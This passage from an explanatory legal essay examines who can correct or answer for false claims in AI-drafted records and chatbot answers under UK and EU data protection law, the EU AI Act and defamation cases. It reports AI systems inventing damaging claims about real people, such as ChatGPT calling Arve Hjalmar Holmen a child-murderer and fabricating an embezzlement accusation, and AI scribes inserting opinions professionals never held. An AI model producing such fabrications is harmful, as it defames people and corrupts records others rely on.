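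The false sentence reads "He served a two-day exclusion last spring for fighting." Article 16 gives people a right to rectification, so Leo's mother can ask the employer to correct the sentence. The employer normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. Under Article 18, she can also ask it to restrict the sentence in the meantime, so that staff could store it but generally could not use it until somebody had checked it.

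That check should be easy because UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and the school's records will show that Leo's brother served the exclusion. The employer could delete the sentence, or mark it as wrong and keep it if staff had already acted on it and later readers would need to know why.

The claim that Leo sleeps badly would be harder to settle. If the employer has deleted the recording, its only evidence is the mother's account and the note it contradicts, which a professional approved. But Article 5 also requires controllers to be able to show that they comply, so arguably the employer has to find a basis for the sentence and the mother doesn't have to disprove it.

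The UK data protection regulator says in its guidance on rectification that it may be difficult to call an opinion inaccurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and whose it is. Suppose the note also said that the mother "seemed evasive" about Leo's absences, and she disagrees. Even if the opinion stays in the note, she could ask the employer to add her account, since Article 16 lets people complete an incomplete record with a "supplementary statement". The regulator similarly says that a diagnosis that later proves wrong should usually stay in the file alongside the correct one, because it is part of an accurate history of the patient's treatment.

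AI drafts complicate this. If the scribe generated "seemed evasive" and the nurse approved it without noticing, the file credits her with an opinion she never held. That is an error of fact, so the mother should be able to have it corrected. But the nurse would have to admit that she had signed an opinion that wasn't hers, and without the original draft nobody could show where the words came from. The London man's false diabetes diagnosis raises the same issue, because no doctor seems to have believed he had diabetes, so there was no honest misdiagnosis to keep on file.

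Under Article 19 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the controller must also tell every recipient of the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must name those recipients if the person the data is about asks. If the employer had sent Leo's note to his doctor and the council, it would have to tell both about the correction, and each would then have its own duty to keep accurate records.

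Article 19 helps less with conclusions that people have already drawn from the false sentence. A teacher who read about the exclusion may have written "can be aggressive" in Leo's next report. A search for "exclusion" would not find that remark, and it would look like the teacher's independent opinion. The right to rectification also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in the file.

### When human review is only a formality

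Article 22 of the EU GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The UK relaxed its version on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations can now make such decisions more freely if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

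Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rules by having an official sign whatever the software produces. Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018, oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes a similar British standard, under which a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

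In March 2026 the British regulator, the ICO, updated its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), to help organisations work out which decisions count as automated. Its accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

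These standards concern the reviewer's powers more than how many errors the reviewer catches, so an organisation could probably satisfy the regulators with reviewers who catch very few. The doctors in Biro's experiment had the authority, the competence and the patient's message, but still missed most of the errors.

Most drafting tools probably fall outside these rules anyway, because a draft is not a decision. No decision follows from Leo's note alone. Hana's caseworker does make a decision with serious legal effects, but the summary contains no recommendation. A caseworker who read only the summary would be badly informed but would still have to judge the claim, so a human would make the decision.

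A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers a possible way around this problem. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A lawyer could argue that some caseworkers draw just as strongly on summaries. That argument might well fail, because a credit score evaluates a person and suggests a decision, whereas a summary is supposed to report what the person said. The ruling also does not bind British courts.

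The rules are more likely to apply to Education, Health and Care Plans. A final plan binds the council, so an AI draft of one is a draft decision. If an officer approved the draft without reading it, the software would in effect have decided how many hours of speech therapy the child receives. The plan would also contain health data, which could mean the tighter limits apply.

### Which drafting tools the EU AI Act covers

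Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Awareness may not be enough, since faulty advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time to read, but the Act sets no minimum time, and Article 14 sets no detection rate that reviewers must reach.

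These duties apply only to high-risk systems. An annex to the Act lists the uses that count, including the following:

| Area | Uses listed as high-risk | Where a drafting tool might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the level of education someone should receive; detecting cheating in tests | A tool that proposes a child's support might count; one that puts a teacher's marks into prose probably would not |
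| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; evaluating the reliability of evidence; profiling suspects; lie detection | A tool that only turns body-camera audio into a report does not clearly match any listed use |
| Migration | Helping authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications; assessing risks that a person poses; identifying people; lie detection | A tool that summarises asylum interviews probably counts, unless an exemption applies |

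The list also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. A council's AI scribe for care assessments might come close to this category, depending on whether it only records the conversation or also suggests what the person needs.

Article 6 then exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list. One exemption is for a tool that performs only a "preparatory task" before a human assessment. The Act's introductory text gives the examples of file handling (including text and speech processing) and document translation. A supplier could plausibly describe summarising an interview as preparatory too. A separate exemption covers tools that improve work a human has already completed, such as by polishing a document's language. That might cover software that corrects the grammar in a school report, but not software that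 generates half of its content.

To qualify for these exemptions, a system must not pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, including by materially influencing a decision. A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. If an EU country used a tool like the Home Office's, Hana's lawyer could argue that a wrong date in a summary can materially influence whether she gets asylum. The supplier would reply that the caseworker still has the transcript. The supplier makes the first assessment and must document it, although regulators can challenge it later. Suppliers therefore have a reason to call a tool preparatory even if busy officials treat its output as the evidence.

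None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for the uses in the table from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, including some medical devices. Systems already on the market also have a grace period. The Act does not bind British public bodies such as the Home Office, so Hana could not rely on it in any case.

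### Chatbot answers that nobody reviews

No professional approves a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it gave his home town and number of sons correctly. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 (noyb, 2025).

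noyb argues that the false answer broke the accuracy rule in Article 5 and that a general warning about mistakes does not excuse it. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. When Holmen had contacted OpenAI himself, he had received a standard reply.

ChatGPT would be harder to correct than Leo's file, because the model generates each answer anew and there may be no stored sentence to change. In an earlier dispute about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the information, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. ChatGPT can now search the internet and no longer calls Holmen a murderer. But TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb believes the false information remains in the system.

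Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, asks the more basic legal question of whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data, and suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If ChatGPT's answer about Holmen were not personal data, he would have no right under the GDPR to have it corrected. That would be strange, because the answer gave a full name, a town, a date and a prison sentence, and nothing in it presented these details as fiction.

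The complaint had not produced a decision by late November 2026. noyb had filed it in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office was too minor for Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, to take charge. According to noyb, the Commission was nevertheless leading the case by the end of June 2025. In September 2026 the Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI since 2021. The report has sections on transparency, children and automated decisions, but none devoted to accuracy.

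The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group. The summary included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in the US state of Georgia, and the court ruled against him in May 2025.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning in Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was negligent. The court held that knowing it can make mistakes does not by itself make a publisher negligent, and Walters offered nothing to rebut an expert who called OpenAI's precautions industry-leading. Walters admitted that he had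 suffered no actual damage. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

The facts of *Walters v OpenAI* were unusually good for OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the argument about sceptical readers to weaken as people trust AI more.

No appeal appears to have followed, but courts have since been less willing to accept similar defences. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a claim over 22 statements by Google's AI, including an invented criminal record. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, treated the Walters case as different because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties gathered evidence. Starbuck also says he had warned Google before the 22 statements appeared. The judge has not decided whether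 Google is liable, or whether its warnings to users protect it.

In May 2026, a court in Munich went further and treated Google's AI overview, the summary that appears above its search results, as Google's own statement. The overview had falsely linked publishers to subscription scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

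SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) contrasts this with a Berlin trademark ruling four days later. There, the AI text stayed close to its linked sources, and the court did not treat it as Google's own commercial message. A company may therefore be most at risk of liability when its software adds claims missing from its sources. American law could lead to a similar result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that the law protecting American websites from liability for other people's posts does not cover text that a company's own AI writes.

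### Who answers when a professional signs a false claim

A professional's signature on AI-generated text also changes the legal position, because it gives readers less reason to doubt what they read. Riehl had good reason to doubt what ChatGPT told him, but a teacher who opens Leo's file sees a nurse's name and no warning. AEI (2025), an American think tank, similarly argues that if a newspaper prints a chatbot's false accusation, the victim has a better chance of winning a case against the newspaper than against the chatbot's maker.

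For a false claim in an official record, the answer depends on the kind of case:

| Type of case | Who usually answers |
|---|---|
| Request to correct the record | The employer, as controller |
| Compensation for a data protection breach | The employer, and the supplier if it broke its own duties or ignored instructions |
| Negligence that harmed someone | The signer, though the employer normally pays for mistakes that staff make at work |
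| Professional discipline | The signer |
| Breach of the contract for the tool | The supplier, but only to the employer |

Suppliers may soon face more claims in the EU, where new product liability rules that cover software are due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so they might help a patient injured by a wrong dose but would not help someone who had lost only a job or a good reputation.

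The best argument for holding the signer responsible is that they are best placed to catch the error. The employer and the supplier were not in the room when Leo's mother said "fifteen". If the nurse could blame the software, she would have less reason to read the draft, and readers of the file could no longer treat her name as a guarantee. Personal responsibility also gives the family someone to question. California relies on this idea in requiring police officers to sign AI-assisted reports to verify the facts.

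But the signer can't fix the tool or reduce the workload. Suppose a nurse reviews 20 drafts a day for 200 days a year, and 5% of them contain one false claim, for a total of 200 false claims. If she catches 90% of them, 20 still enter the record over her signature. In the search model from the first section, catching 90% takes eleven and a half minutes per draft, or nearly four hours a day. If her employer allows only half that time, she will miss about 63 false claims a year. Disciplining her might make her more careful, but she would still be about two hours short each day.

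The court's reasoning that OpenAI was not negligent merely because its product sometimes makes mistakes should also apply to the nurse, if she checks 4,000 drafts carefully and misses a few errors. She should be responsible for not reading a draft, or for approving a claim she had reason to doubt. Her employer controls the time allowed, the settings and whether anyone audits the results, so it should be responsible for a system that makes proper checking impossible. The Victorian commissioner took this approach to the report about the doll.

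The supplier should be held responsible for faults it knew about and hid, or could reasonably have fixed. This is hard to enforce under existing law because the person in the record has no contract with the supplier and may not know which product wrote the draft. To divide the blame fairly, a court would need the original draft, the recording and some evidence of how long the signer had to check it. If the employer deletes all of these, the signature may be the only evidence left of who was at fault.
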